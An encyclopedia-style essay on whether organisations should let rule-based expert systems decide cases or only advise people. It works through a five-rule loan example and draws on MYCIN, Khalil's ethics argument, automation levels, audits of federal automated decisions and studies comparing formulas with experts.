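# Whether expert systems should replace human decision makers in organisations or only advise them

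## What an expert system is and the case for using it only as an adviser

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge, usually if-then rules supplied by human experts, to particular cases. University laboratories developed the earliest ones in the 1960s and 1970s for use in chemistry and medicine. By the late 1980s, banks, insurers, manufacturers and public agencies had their own for work such as assessing credit and interpreting tax rules. An organisation can give such a program an advisory role, in which it recommends or comments and a person with authority decides, or a replacement role, in which its output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Business ethicists have long disputed whether organisations should ever permit the replacement role. Omar Khalil, a lecturer in information systems, made the classic case against it in a 1993 article in the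 *Journal of Business Ethics*.

### Inside an expert system

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which stores the rules and facts of the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them to the facts of a case. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes this design. It was written by the builders of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. Conventional business software keeps the rules of the business in the program code, so changing a policy means reprogramming. The owner of an expert system can add or delete a rule without changing the engine. Because the two parts are separate, suppliers can also sell an engine with no knowledge in it. *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report by the London consultancy Butler Cox for its corporate members, puts the price of some of these empty "shells" at a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

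Much of the knowledge base consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The builders of MYCIN give the example of opening a safe. Trying every combination is an algorithm, a procedure that must eventually succeed, whereas listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is much faster but may fail. An expert system can therefore run exactly as designed and still reach a wrong conclusion, as a human specialist can.

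Suppose a bank gives its branches a small expert system for personal loans, with five rules:

1. If all monthly debt payments, with the new loan included, come to less than 30% of take-home pay, then the loan is affordable.
2. If the applicant has held the same job for at least two years, then income is stable.
3. If the applicant has missed no more than one payment in the past two years, then the repayment record is acceptable.
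4. If the loan is affordable, income is stable and the repayment record is acceptable, then the credit risk is low.
5. If the credit risk is low and the loan is for no more than £10,000, then approve the loan.

An applicant asks for a loan of £8,000 over three years. She takes home £2,000 a month, already pays £300 a month on a car, and would pay £260 a month on the new loan. She has held her job for four years and missed one credit-card payment last spring. Her debt payments would come to £560 a month, or 28% of her take-home pay, so the loan counts as affordable under rule 1. Her income counts as stable under rule 2, and her record as acceptable under rule 3. These three results satisfy rule 4, so her credit risk is rated low. Because £8,000 is also under the limit, the result under rule 5 is "approve".

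Working from the facts to a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which works from the goal back to the facts. In the loan example, the engine starts with the goal of deciding whether to approve the loan and looks for a rule that could settle it. It finds rule 5, which requires the credit risk. Rule 4 can supply the credit risk but depends on whether the loan is affordable, and rule 1 can determine that but requires the applicant's take-home pay. No rule can supply her pay, so the system prompts the clerk for it. Both methods give the same answer, but backward chaining prompts the clerk only for facts that some rule requires.

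The chain of rules can also be used to explain the program's actions. William van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, describes two commands for this. A user who types WHY in reply to a question sees the rule that the engine is trying to apply, and typing WHY again shows the rule that needs that rule's conclusion. A clerk who keeps typing WHY when prompted for how long the applicant has held her job would see rule 2, then rule 4, then rule 5. The other command, HOW, lists the rules that established a finding. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code; the team realised that the same display in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argue that both experts and non-experts are more likely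 to accept a program that can explain its actions. These explanations show which rules the engine used but do not justify the rules themselves, so the clerk could not use WHY to find out why the bank chose 30% rather than 35%.

Rules can also handle uncertainty. MYCIN gave each finding a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN calculated the certainty of its conclusion by multiplying the lowest certainty among the conditions by the strength of the rule. If the bank gave rule 4 a strength of 0.8, and the clerk was only 0.7 sure how long the applicant had been in her job, the finding of low risk would have a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Somebody at the bank then has to decide how much certainty is enough to approve a loan.

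The five loan rules are also convenient because they depend on numbers, which many real rules don't. O'Leary and Kingston, in *Artificial Intelligence in Business II*, quote a rule from a financial planning system. The rule applies only if the market has been rising "recently" and the client handles money "carefully", and the user has to judge both. In O'Leary's tests, students and business consultants entering evidence about identical situations sometimes interpreted the same data in opposite ways, and expert judges also disagreed. Two branches with the same knowledge base could therefore treat the same customer differently because their clerks disagreed about what a word meant.

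Up to rule 4, the loan program only describes the applicant. Rule 5 names an action, and whether this is advice or a decision depends on what the bank has arranged to happen next. It is advice if "approve" appears on a loan officer's screen and the officer chooses whether to sign, and a decision if the same output releases £8,000 into the applicant's account. If the applicant has missed a second payment, rule 3 fails, the program cannot establish that the risk is low, and it does not approve the loan. A loan officer could ask about the payments, learn that she was in hospital both times, and lend her the money anyway. If the program has replaced the officer, the refusal goes out without anyone asking.

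### Why organisations wanted them

Organisations wanted expert systems mainly because experts were scarce. Bruce Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, a paper on possible uses aboard NASA's space station, traces every reason for building one to this scarcity, and adds that even where there is enough expertise, it is never close enough to the people who need it in a hurry. The accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand found its American tax specialists mostly answering simple questions, and spent about $1 million on a program that let general audit staff answer them. Butler Cox counts consistency as a second gain, because branch offices could easily have read the same complicated law differently. Witteman and Krol, in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, also recall the expectation that computers would not get tired, bored or distracted by irrelevant details.

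Volume mattered most in credit. American Express set no fixed spending limit for its cardholders, so it had to judge large numbers of purchases one by one. A mainframe approved many of these using statistical criteria. The rest went to 300 human authorisers, who became a bottleneck. They might have to consult up to 13 databases for a single answer. The company built an expert system to help the authorisers with the harder cases but left the final decision to them.

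Most organisations seem to have used expert systems mainly as advisers. Buchanan reports that the systems then served more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements for technicians or experts. In the pilot projects that Butler Cox found in European retail banks, the program helped branch staff to weigh the risk of a loan and do the paperwork, and it referred any application beyond the branch's authority to head office. The line between advising and deciding was not always clear. Some employers used an expert system to filter out obviously unsuitable job applicants, which Butler Cox describes as drawing up a shortlist and leaving the decision to the employer. But the employer seems to have no decision left to make about an applicant whom the system has filtered out. Ambitions also went beyond assistance. O'Leary and Kingston describe artificial intelligence as promising to take over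 some or all of the decision-making process.

How much the choice of role matters depends partly on the kind of decision. Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School, in *Planning and Control Systems* (1965), divided management into operational control, management control and strategic planning, and later writers turned these into three levels of decision. Operational decisions settle routine single cases, such as one customer's loan or the parts list for one computer order. XCON, an expert system at the manufacturer Digital Equipment, produced such parts lists. Tactical decisions, Anthony's management control, concern the medium-term use of resources, such as how much a branch may lend this year or whether £10,000 is the right ceiling. Strategic decisions set the organisation's aims and direction, such as whether the bank should lend to private customers at all.

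The tax and credit examples involve operational decisions, as would be expected if expert systems hold less promise for management than for technical fields such as medical diagnosis. *Expert vs. Management Support Systems* argues that they do, because managers are not experts in the sense of applying a formal body of knowledge. An experienced lender can state rules for granting a loan, but it is much less clear what rules a board follows when it chooses a market. A ban on replacing human decision makers with expert systems would therefore mainly affect operational decisions, where the systems were most capable and the savings largest.

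### Khalil's argument

Khalil, then a visiting lecturer at the University of Massachusetts at Dartmouth, asked in what capacity organisations should use expert systems; he did not propose giving them up. He argued that an expert system depends on its information, its inferential rules and its decision criteria, and that each of these may be flawed. In the loan program, for example, the file may list the applicant's pay incorrectly, rule 2 may give the wrong result for people who change jobs to earn more, and 30% may be a bad cutoff.

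He gives three reasons for ethical concern about letting the systems decide: they lack human intelligence, they lack emotions and values, and they may incorporate bias, by intention or by accident. For these reasons, he writes, artificial ethics "seems to be science fiction". He concludes that organisations should use expert systems only as advisers, and that managers who use them in decision making should not absolve themselves of legal and ethical responsibility. His references include the opposing essays that John Searle and the Churchlands published in *Scientific American* in 1990 on whether a machine could think, as well as business articles on legal liability and on putting expert systems to work.

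Nearly the same reasons reappear in *Exploitation of expert system in identifying organizational ethics through controlling decision making* (Kilani and Haikal, 2020), which set out to measure how lack of human intelligence, lack of emotions, lack of values, and accidental bias influence ethical decision making. *Business Ethics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Haenlein, Huang and Kaplan, 2022), which introduced a special issue of the journal that had published Khalil's article, cited that article as evidence of how early the subject had appeared there.

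To get from the reasons to the conclusions, the argument needs some help. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Some decisions in organisations are ethical ones, and making them well takes human attributes.
2. Expert systems lack human intelligence.
3. Expert systems lack emotions and values.
4. Expert systems may contain intentional or accidental bias.
5. The person who keeps the decision has what the system lacks.
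6. Advice from a flawed system is safer than decisions by that system.
7. So organisations should use expert systems only as advisers.
8. So managers keep legal and ethical responsibility for decisions in which they use expert systems.

Lines 5 and 6 are not in Khalil's abstract, but the advice-only rule doesn't follow without them. Khalil claims that all the expert systems available in 1993 lack intelligence, emotions and values, but only that any one of them may be biased. A bank could therefore, in principle, look for bias in its own system's rules and remove it.

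Khalil's conclusion that managers may not blame the machine is a weaker claim than the advice-only rule, and someone could accept it while rejecting the rule. A bank might have to answer for its lending even if its program were faultless and no person looked at the individual cases.

An expert system's defects are a reason to use it only as an adviser if the human making the decision does better on the same points, or at least catches what the program gets wrong. That may not be so. A loan officer with forty files on the desk may give each of them very little thought or sympathy, and loan officers have biases of their own.

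Using an expert system only as an adviser is not necessarily safer. Seasonal workers rarely hold one job for two years, so rule 2 works against them however reliably they repay. If the program made the decisions, it would approve none of them. If it only advised, they would get loans only where a loan officer noticed the problem, had the authority to overrule the program's recommendation, and used it.

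## The difference between advising and deciding

Anyone who wants expert systems to advise but not to decide has to say where advising stops, and many working arrangements fall close to that line. The bank in the previous section could give its loan program any of five roles without changing a rule:

1. The program supplies information if it shows the loan officer that the applicant's debts would take 28% of her pay and offers no view on the loan.
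2. It critiques if the officer enters a proposed decision first and the program comments on it, perhaps by pointing out that the officer is about to refuse someone who satisfies every rule.
3. It recommends if it displays "approve" before the officer has proposed anything, and nothing happens until the officer acts.
4. It decides unless a person objects if it displays "approve" and the money goes out at five o'clock, whether or not the officer has looked at the file.
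5. It decides alone if it releases the money and the officer hears about it afterwards or never.

An expert system advises when it supplies information, critiques or recommends, and it replaces the human decision maker when it decides alone. *Expert system for automatic authorization of deficits* (Zalama Casanova, Lopez Coronado and colleagues, 1989) describes a system for bank overdrafts that was designed to run without any human intervention and would therefore decide alone. A system that decides unless a person objects is harder to classify, because its role depends on what that person does before the deadline for objecting.

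The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019), an updated edition of a 2007 guide for Australian government agencies, has a similar list, running from commentary on the law to making the decision. It also includes systems that guide an official through the relevant facts and law and close off irrelevant paths. Even if such a system never recommends anything, part of the case is already settled when the official reaches the end, because somebody chose in advance which paths were irrelevant.

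Engineers had a finer scale than advising or deciding before most businesses had heard of expert systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, and at levels 3 and 4 it picks one that the person may ignore. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 to level 10 it does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person what it did.

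Most of the bank's options fit this scale. Supplying information is roughly level 2, recommending covers levels 3 to 5, deciding unless a person objects is level 6, and deciding alone covers the levels above that. Critiquing doesn't fit, because above level 1 the computer always acts first and the person responds. The top of the scale also matters more to a bank than it might to the operator of an underwater arm, who can often see on a screen that the arm has missed. A bank may wait years to learn that a loan was bad, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so nobody is likely to correct the program's decisions without being told about them.

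The levels describe how engineers have set up the equipment, regardless of how the person uses it. An operator who studies the proposal for ten minutes and one who presses the button without reading it can both be working at level 5.

### Structured and unstructured decisions

Management writers asked which decisions a computer could take over. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions, which he meant as two ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and people have worked out a definite procedure for it. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential", so whoever faces it must rely on general intelligence.

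Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, renamed the two ends "structured" and "unstructured" because Simon's words suggested too close a tie to computers. They also borrowed his three phases of a decision: finding a problem that calls for a decision (intelligence), working out possible courses of action (design), and selecting one (choice). In a fully structured decision, people can write rules for all three phases. Their example is a simple stockroom where demand, delivery times and costs are well known. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the computer can place the order. If people can write rules for only one or two of the phases, the decision is semi-structured, and the person and the machine can divide the work. If they can't write rules for any phase, the decision is unstructured, and the computer can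 only provide data and useful ways of displaying it.

Gorry and Morton combined this scale with Anthony's three levels of management because the two measure different things. A loan to a family business with no written accounts is an operational decision, but there may be no procedure for making it. Choosing the site of a new warehouse is closer to strategy, but much of the work may be calculating transport costs.

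They then split the software in the same way. Structured decision systems would handle the structured part of the grid, and "management decision systems", later called "decision support systems", would help managers with the rest. When expert systems reached business in the 1980s, the same division could be used to distinguish them from decision support systems. A decision support system would let a manager explore a loosely defined problem using data and models, but leave the judgement to the manager. An expert system would apply judgement encoded in its rules to answer a narrower problem. On this view, the type of software determines its role, and an expert system tends towards deciding.

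John Edwards, a British management scientist, doubted that expert systems were distinct from decision support systems, and asked whether they are really different in the title of his 1992 article on expert systems in management and administration. Most expert systems in organisations supported somebody who still made the decision, as decision support systems do. Edgar Whitley (1990), in *Expert systems: true support for the process of decision making*, went further and proposed building expert systems to provide this support. He thought that designers cared too much about the answer, when many users cared more about how the program had reached it. A user who can follow the process can allow for circumstances missing from the knowledge base, or look for alternatives when the answer is unwelcome.

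Simon's definition causes another difficulty for anyone who hopes to infer an expert system's proper role from the type of decision. A decision is programmed to the extent that somebody has worked out a procedure for it, so decisions change category as people work out more procedures, including by building expert systems. Lending was a matter of a branch manager's judgement until somebody wrote down the manager's rules of thumb. A thoroughly structured decision can also go wrong, as it does for the seasonal workers who fail the bank's two-year rule. So even when a decision is structured enough to hand to a program, the organisation still has to consider whether it should do so.

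### A test of who decides

It makes sense to look at the person to work out who is deciding, because neither the type of software nor the type of decision settles that. A loan officer who receives the program's output really decides a case only if four things are true.

The officer needs authority to depart from the system's output, and that authority has to be usable. If the officer must send head office a written defence of every departure but can agree with a click, the officer has less authority than the job description suggests.

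The officer also needs a way to learn about the case other than from the program's conclusion. The applicant's file is the minimum, since the officer may weigh the same facts differently. A telephone call is better because it can bring in facts the program never had. Government Executive's *Bytes vs. Brains* describes a US Small Business Administration program that checked whether firms qualified for a contracting scheme in poor areas. Analysts reviewed its findings, and when it failed to recognise a rural address, one of them would research the location. Robert Neches, a computer scientist, told the magazine that for any problem hard enough to need a computer's help, there is "usually one more factor than you've put into the machine".

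The third requirement is time. How much the officer needs depends on the case, since a forged payslip may be obvious at a glance while a misleading set of accounts can take a day to detect. The last requirement is the competence to disagree with the program. A trainee who has never assessed a loan without it may have the file, enough time and full authority to overrule it, and still not know when to do so.

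These conditions overlap with the seven criteria in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) for identifying human involvement that is only nominal. Four of the criteria are time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the outcome. The other three concern the support operators receive, how far they must adapt to the machine, and how much legal liability they bear.

All four conditions describe an opportunity to decide. An officer's position may meet all of them and the officer may still accept whatever the system recommends, a habit that experimenters have studied at length as automation bias. The system therefore makes the decision in an arrangement that fails the test, and may still make it in one that passes.

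### Hard cases

The Authorizer's Assistant, American Express's expert system for unusual card purchases, appears only to have advised. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it showed the human authoriser an assessment of the cardholder's creditworthiness, a recommendation to grant or decline, and a further screen with the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one. It could also suggest polite questions for the authoriser to ask the cardholder by telephone. It could not infer anything from the shop's name, or make allowances for a caller who said that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. The authoriser could do both, and so had independent information as well as the final say.

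It is less clear whether the authorisers were competent to overrule the system. In validation tests the system handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorisers. Kingston does not say who judged which answers were correct. Suppose that both figures apply to the same transactions and that the only choices were to approve or decline. If the authorisers caught every one of the system's mistakes, they would have disagreed with it in 18.5% of cases (its 3.5% of mistakes plus their own 15%) and been right in about one disagreement in five. If they shared any of its mistakes, the proportion would be lower. An authoriser who wanted to improve on the system therefore had to be selective about when to overrule it, and to rely on information the system could not use, such as the telephone call.

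By 1992 the Authorizer's Assistant no longer only gave advice. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), written by employees of American Express and its software supplier, explains that the system settled some of the charges referred to it automatically and passed the others to an authoriser with advice. Its sister system, the Credit Assistant, reviewed accounts that statistical models had marked as risky. When the volume of work was unexpectedly high, a manager could use a control panel to give the Credit Assistant more authority to resolve certain cases without a person. Whether a person decided a particular cardholder's case could therefore depend on how busy the office was that day.

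Journalists had described the company's technology in stronger terms than "assistant". Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* said that "the computer will decide" whether to approve a purchase such as a $5,000 rug, and Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, credited the Authorizer's Assistant with the work of 700 authorisers. That figure could be right even if people still approved most of the charges, because a program can also save labour by making each authoriser faster.

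US federal agencies had mixed the two roles on a much larger scale in the 1970s, using conventional programs. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies and published the results in *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* (Comptroller General of the United States, 1976). Computers were taking more than 1.7 billion actions a year that nobody reviewed, including issuing $26 billion in payments (excluding payroll) and $10 billion in bills. The true figures were higher, because many agencies could not supply the data. The auditors left out systems whose recommendations people always checked before acting on them. Of the 128 applications the agencies described, 35 released all their output without review, and another 42 released at least 90% of it without review.

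Most of the applications followed a principle called management by exception, under which the program sends certain cases to a person and acts on the rest. A stock system might release every purchase order up to $5,000 and hold larger ones for an employee. Whether the system advises or decides therefore depends on the size of the order. An employee with time and information can decide on the larger orders, but no person decides whether to release each smaller one. The manager who set the limit chose only which orders an employee would look at.

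This arrangement also depends on the program picking out the right exceptions. One Army agency used a special code to stop its computer from issuing radioactive items automatically, so that staff could check that the recipients were authorised to have them and knew the precautions. Army auditors examined 86 such items and found the wrong code on 29. In a single year the computer filled at least 38 orders for 18 of the miscoded items. The staff responsible had the authority and competence to check these orders, and presumably would have found the time, but never saw them. A later study concluded that the recipients could use the items safely.

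A recommendation that takes effect by default has the same weakness in a milder form. If the loan officer reads a file at three o'clock and deliberately lets the five o'clock deadline pass, the officer seems to have decided. If the officer spends the afternoon with another customer and never opens the file, the program has decided, but the money still goes out and the records may look identical. The bank could tell the two cases apart by requiring the officer to confirm each one, but then the program would only be recommending again, and most of the saved labour would be lost.

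Having a person sign off a recommendation doesn't settle whether the system is advising or deciding. Government Executive describes a system that the US Marine Corps was testing for its Harrier jets, which could weigh more than 26,000 factors and produce six months of flight schedules. Some would call it decision support because a person has to sign, but no commander can recheck 26,000 factors. A commander who knows the squadron can still notice that a particular pilot has just come back from an injury, and move that pilot's flight. The commander may therefore really decide about that pilot but have almost no part in the rest of the schedule.

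Wagner calls the extreme case "quasi-automation", in which a person acts as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. The examples involve modern algorithms that rank people or posts, not rule-based expert systems. Social media moderators often have a few seconds to judge each item that one algorithm has selected, while another checks their answers for consistency. European border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure, from the EU's border agency, covers the whole encounter at the desk, and Wagner infers that guards would hardly get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. The evidence is even weaker for police who search air passengers on a program's advice. Wagner concludes that these officers are unlikely to ignore a lead, based partly on conversations with people who know the work.

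An expert system is only an adviser if officials have time to check its recommendations. This idea holds despite weaknesses in the evidence, because any office can measure how long its officials spend on each case. An official who approves a case every six seconds gets through 600 an hour. Six seconds may be long enough to catch a blank form, but it is too short to find out why an applicant missed two payments. If a problem takes longer than that to notice, the program has made the decision, even though the official formally approved it.

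If a bank officer rarely overrules a program, it can mean that the officer approves its decisions without checking them or that the program is good. Wagner holds that a person with real authority should change the machine's decisions regularly, and that someone who very rarely disagrees probably has too little authority. That is a reasonable suspicion when the system is mediocre. But with a system as accurate as the Authorizer's Assistant was in its tests, even a perfect reviewer would step in only about once in 29 cases, and with a better system hardly ever. To tell which explanation is right, the bank would have to look at the cases in which the program was wrong and count how many the officer caught.

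### Whether the rules' authors have already decided

One objection to this distinction is that a rule-based system never decides anything. On this view, the people who wrote or adopted its rules made the decision in advance, and the program only delivers it, as a letter delivers its writer's refusal. If so, a ban on letting expert systems decide forbids something that can't happen.

Much of this is right. The Comptroller General of the United States described the federal applications as acting on criteria that management had established, and somebody likewise chose the bank's 30% limit. Setting the limit also exercises discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, officials usually have discretion where a law says that they "may" do something, or where it sets a broad standard such as a "fit and proper person". Whoever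 turns "can afford the loan" into "less than 30% of take-home pay" has exercised this kind of discretion once, for every future applicant. If an applicant at 31% complains, the bank can't reply that the computer refused her, because the bank decided to refuse applicants like her when it adopted the rule.

The objection works for her because the authors had people like her in mind, but it works much less well for cases they did not foresee. The US Navy used a program to choose which aircraft parts to send for overhaul, based partly on how many of each part its units had been using. Its designer believed that units would rarely cancel their orders, so the program did not subtract cancelled orders. Units did cancel orders, so the recorded usage was too high and the program sent parts for repair that nobody needed. Auditors put the cost at more than $3 million a year. It is hard to name the person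 who decided to make these repairs, since the designer was mistaken about cancellations and the managers adopted a program they thought would repair what was needed.

Faulty data can produce the same result even when the rules are sound. The Veterans Administration paid trainees an allowance that was supposed to fall every six months as their wages rose. On some forms, clerks left out the code that triggered the reductions, so the computer kept paying the highest rate. Auditors found the code missing from 22 of the 121 forms they tested and estimated the potential overpayments at $700,000.

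When a bank's expert system has only five rules, a manager can read them and work out what they will do to almost any applicant. No one can go through all the combinations of several hundred rules. Even if each rule was sensible when its author wrote it, the program will give some applicants a result that no author considered.

Many careful authors write rules that send unusual cases to a person, and a defender of the objection could point out that this helps. But a program can refer only the cases that its rules describe as unusual. If the bank added a rule that sent everyone with two missed payments to a loan officer, the applicant who had been in hospital would get her hearing. The bank would have to think of missed payments before it could write that rule, and other applicants will have problems that it did not anticipate.

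## The argument that expert systems lack the understanding to decide

An applicant whose problem no rule covers needs somebody who can grasp what she is saying. That is the intuition behind the first of Khalil's three reasons, that expert systems lack human intelligence. As an argument for using them only as advisers, it runs:

1. Decisions in organisations require an understanding of the case and the common sense to see what matters in it.
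2. Expert systems have neither.
3. So expert systems should not make these decisions.

Line 1 could be a practical claim that a decision maker without understanding will get more cases wrong. It could also be a moral claim that people are owed a decision by someone who understands them, however accurate a program is. Tests of accuracy can settle only the practical claim.

John Searle's essay, which Khalil cites, doesn't support the practical claim. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. He argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't either. But he also stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If Searle is right, line 2 is true of every expert system, but their decisions might still be excellent, so anyone who thinks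 the decisions will be worse has to show examples of bad ones.

### Brittleness

Critics found many bad decisions at the edges of what expert systems covered. A rule base is brittle, meaning it can work well on the cases its authors had in mind and then fail suddenly and without warning on a case outside them. A human specialist who strays into a neighbouring field usually gets worse gradually and notices it happening.

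In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy described how the medical expert system MYCIN would handle a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. It would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before the course was over. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but it did not represent how an illness develops over time and can end in death. McCarthy presumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea first. The case is a good example for limiting expert systems to advice, because a doctor could correct a recommendation that might be fatal if it were simply carried out.

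Douglas Lenat, another American computer scientist, described a program that approved a car loan for a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. The bank's five-rule program would accept that claim too, because rule 2 requires only two years. The bank could add a rule that compares years in the job with the applicant's age, but that rule would not catch a clerk's mistake in entering annual pay of £24,000 as monthly pay, which might make debts of £560 a month seem to take 2% of the applicant's income. A loan officer can catch both mistakes without preparation, because she knows roughly when people start work and what they earn. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down this kind of common sense by hand, and its staff were still adding to it decades later.

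Coats (1991), in *A Critical Look at Expert Systems for Business Information Applications*, judged the business systems of the time "actually quite primitive" and the range of their successes narrow. They tended to succeed where the possible inputs were limited. XCON, for example, worked on orders made up of parts from one manufacturer's catalogue, so the outside world had very little effect on what an order could contain. Brittleness is a much stronger argument against letting a program decide when the cases come from people's lives than when the organisation controls what a case can contain.

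### The Dreyfus stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, thought that the trouble went deeper than missing rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages in learning a skill. Driving was one of their examples:

1. A novice follows rules that take no account of the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed.
2. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to notice things the rules leave out, such as the sound of a straining engine.
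3. A competent driver picks a goal, such as reaching the airport quickly, and uses it to work out which facts and rules matter.
4. A proficient driver sees at once what matters, because the situation resembles earlier ones, but still has to think about what to do. She feels that she is entering a wet bend too fast, and then decides whether to brake.
5. An expert driver sees what to do as well, and her foot has left the accelerator before she has considered anything.

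People rely heavily on rules in the first three stages of learning a skill and very little in the last two. The Dreyfuses concluded that a system built from rules could at best reach the third stage, competence. They also thought that interviewing experts could not fix this, because when a knowledge engineer presses an experienced lender for her rules, she gives the ones she learned as a trainee and stopped using years ago. They made an exception for tasks such as configuring computers, where even experienced people work out the answer step by step.

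Their most striking evidence came from chess. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, although the sums should have left him no attention for reasoning about the board. This test of one player in one game suggests that an expert can do without conscious calculation, but it can't show that the expert's brain follows no unconscious rules.

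Even if experts work by recognising familiar situations, it doesn't follow that no other method can match their results. This inference is the weaker step in the argument. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. Deep Blue was not an expert system of the kind the Dreyfuses were criticising, but it shows that a machine can match an expert's results by a different method. Finding out whether a set of hand-written rules can do the same requires testing one.

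### The MYCIN evaluation

The builders of MYCIN had already run such a test. In an earlier trial, the specialists had known which advice came from the computer and had disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, before the cause of the infection was known. The treatment the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription.

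Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. For each of ten patients, each judge first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. This gave 800 ratings, or 80 for each prescriber.

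| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better | Cases approved by most judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

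MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safest to conclude that it did about as well as good specialists, three of whom were qualified to be judges themselves. Its 65% score also understates its performance, because the judges disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases MYCIN lost, it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had, but the other four rejected this because they wanted a second drug as well.

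The prescribers did worst on a patient with tuberculous meningitis, who accounted for five of the seven missed infections. Yu and colleagues mention that the patient had had headaches and other symptoms for a week before admission, a subtle clue to that diagnosis. MYCIN checked such risk factors every time. A program will check for any rare disease covered by its rules, including one that a doctor might fail to recognise because it didn't come to mind.

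This result is a problem for the Dreyfuses' argument, because a program that follows rules did as well as doctors who were presumably at their fifth stage. The Dreyfuses could fairly answer that the test kept the Stanford doctors from doing what experts are good at, because they saw only a typed summary. The doctors at the county hospital, who had met the patients, missed no infection, and most judges approved of their treatment as often as they approved of MYCIN's. But these doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

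The result is much weaker evidence against the charge of brittleness. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so MYCIN was not tested on anyone whose illness only resembled it. A doctor had also already examined each patient and decided which facts to record, which takes a good deal of understanding.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had called for more evidence of its reliability and effectiveness first. The 1979 study supplied some evidence of reliability, but did not settle whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost or how the law would treat it. MYCIN was also inconvenient to use, because it ran on a large shared computer, had no link to hospital records, and could take half an hour of typed questions and answers to give advice on a limited range of infections. These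 obstacles had little to do with whether MYCIN understood medicine. Its builders did not propose to let it decide, either. The opening instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* describe a program "designed to advise".

### Formulas against experts

Ten patients is a small sample, and psychologists have much more evidence on whether good judgement needs understanding. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert mentally weighs information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the same kind of information. He found about twenty studies, on outcomes such as success in training and breaches of parole, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

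The formulas could be crude. Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, devised one to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. It adds three of the scores, subtracts two others, and classes the patient as neurotic if the result is below 45. On 861 patients it was right 70% of the time. None of the 29 judges who read the same scores did better than 67%.

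Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that nearly a hundred studies had given much the same result. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, the mechanical method was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced experts did no better than others, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

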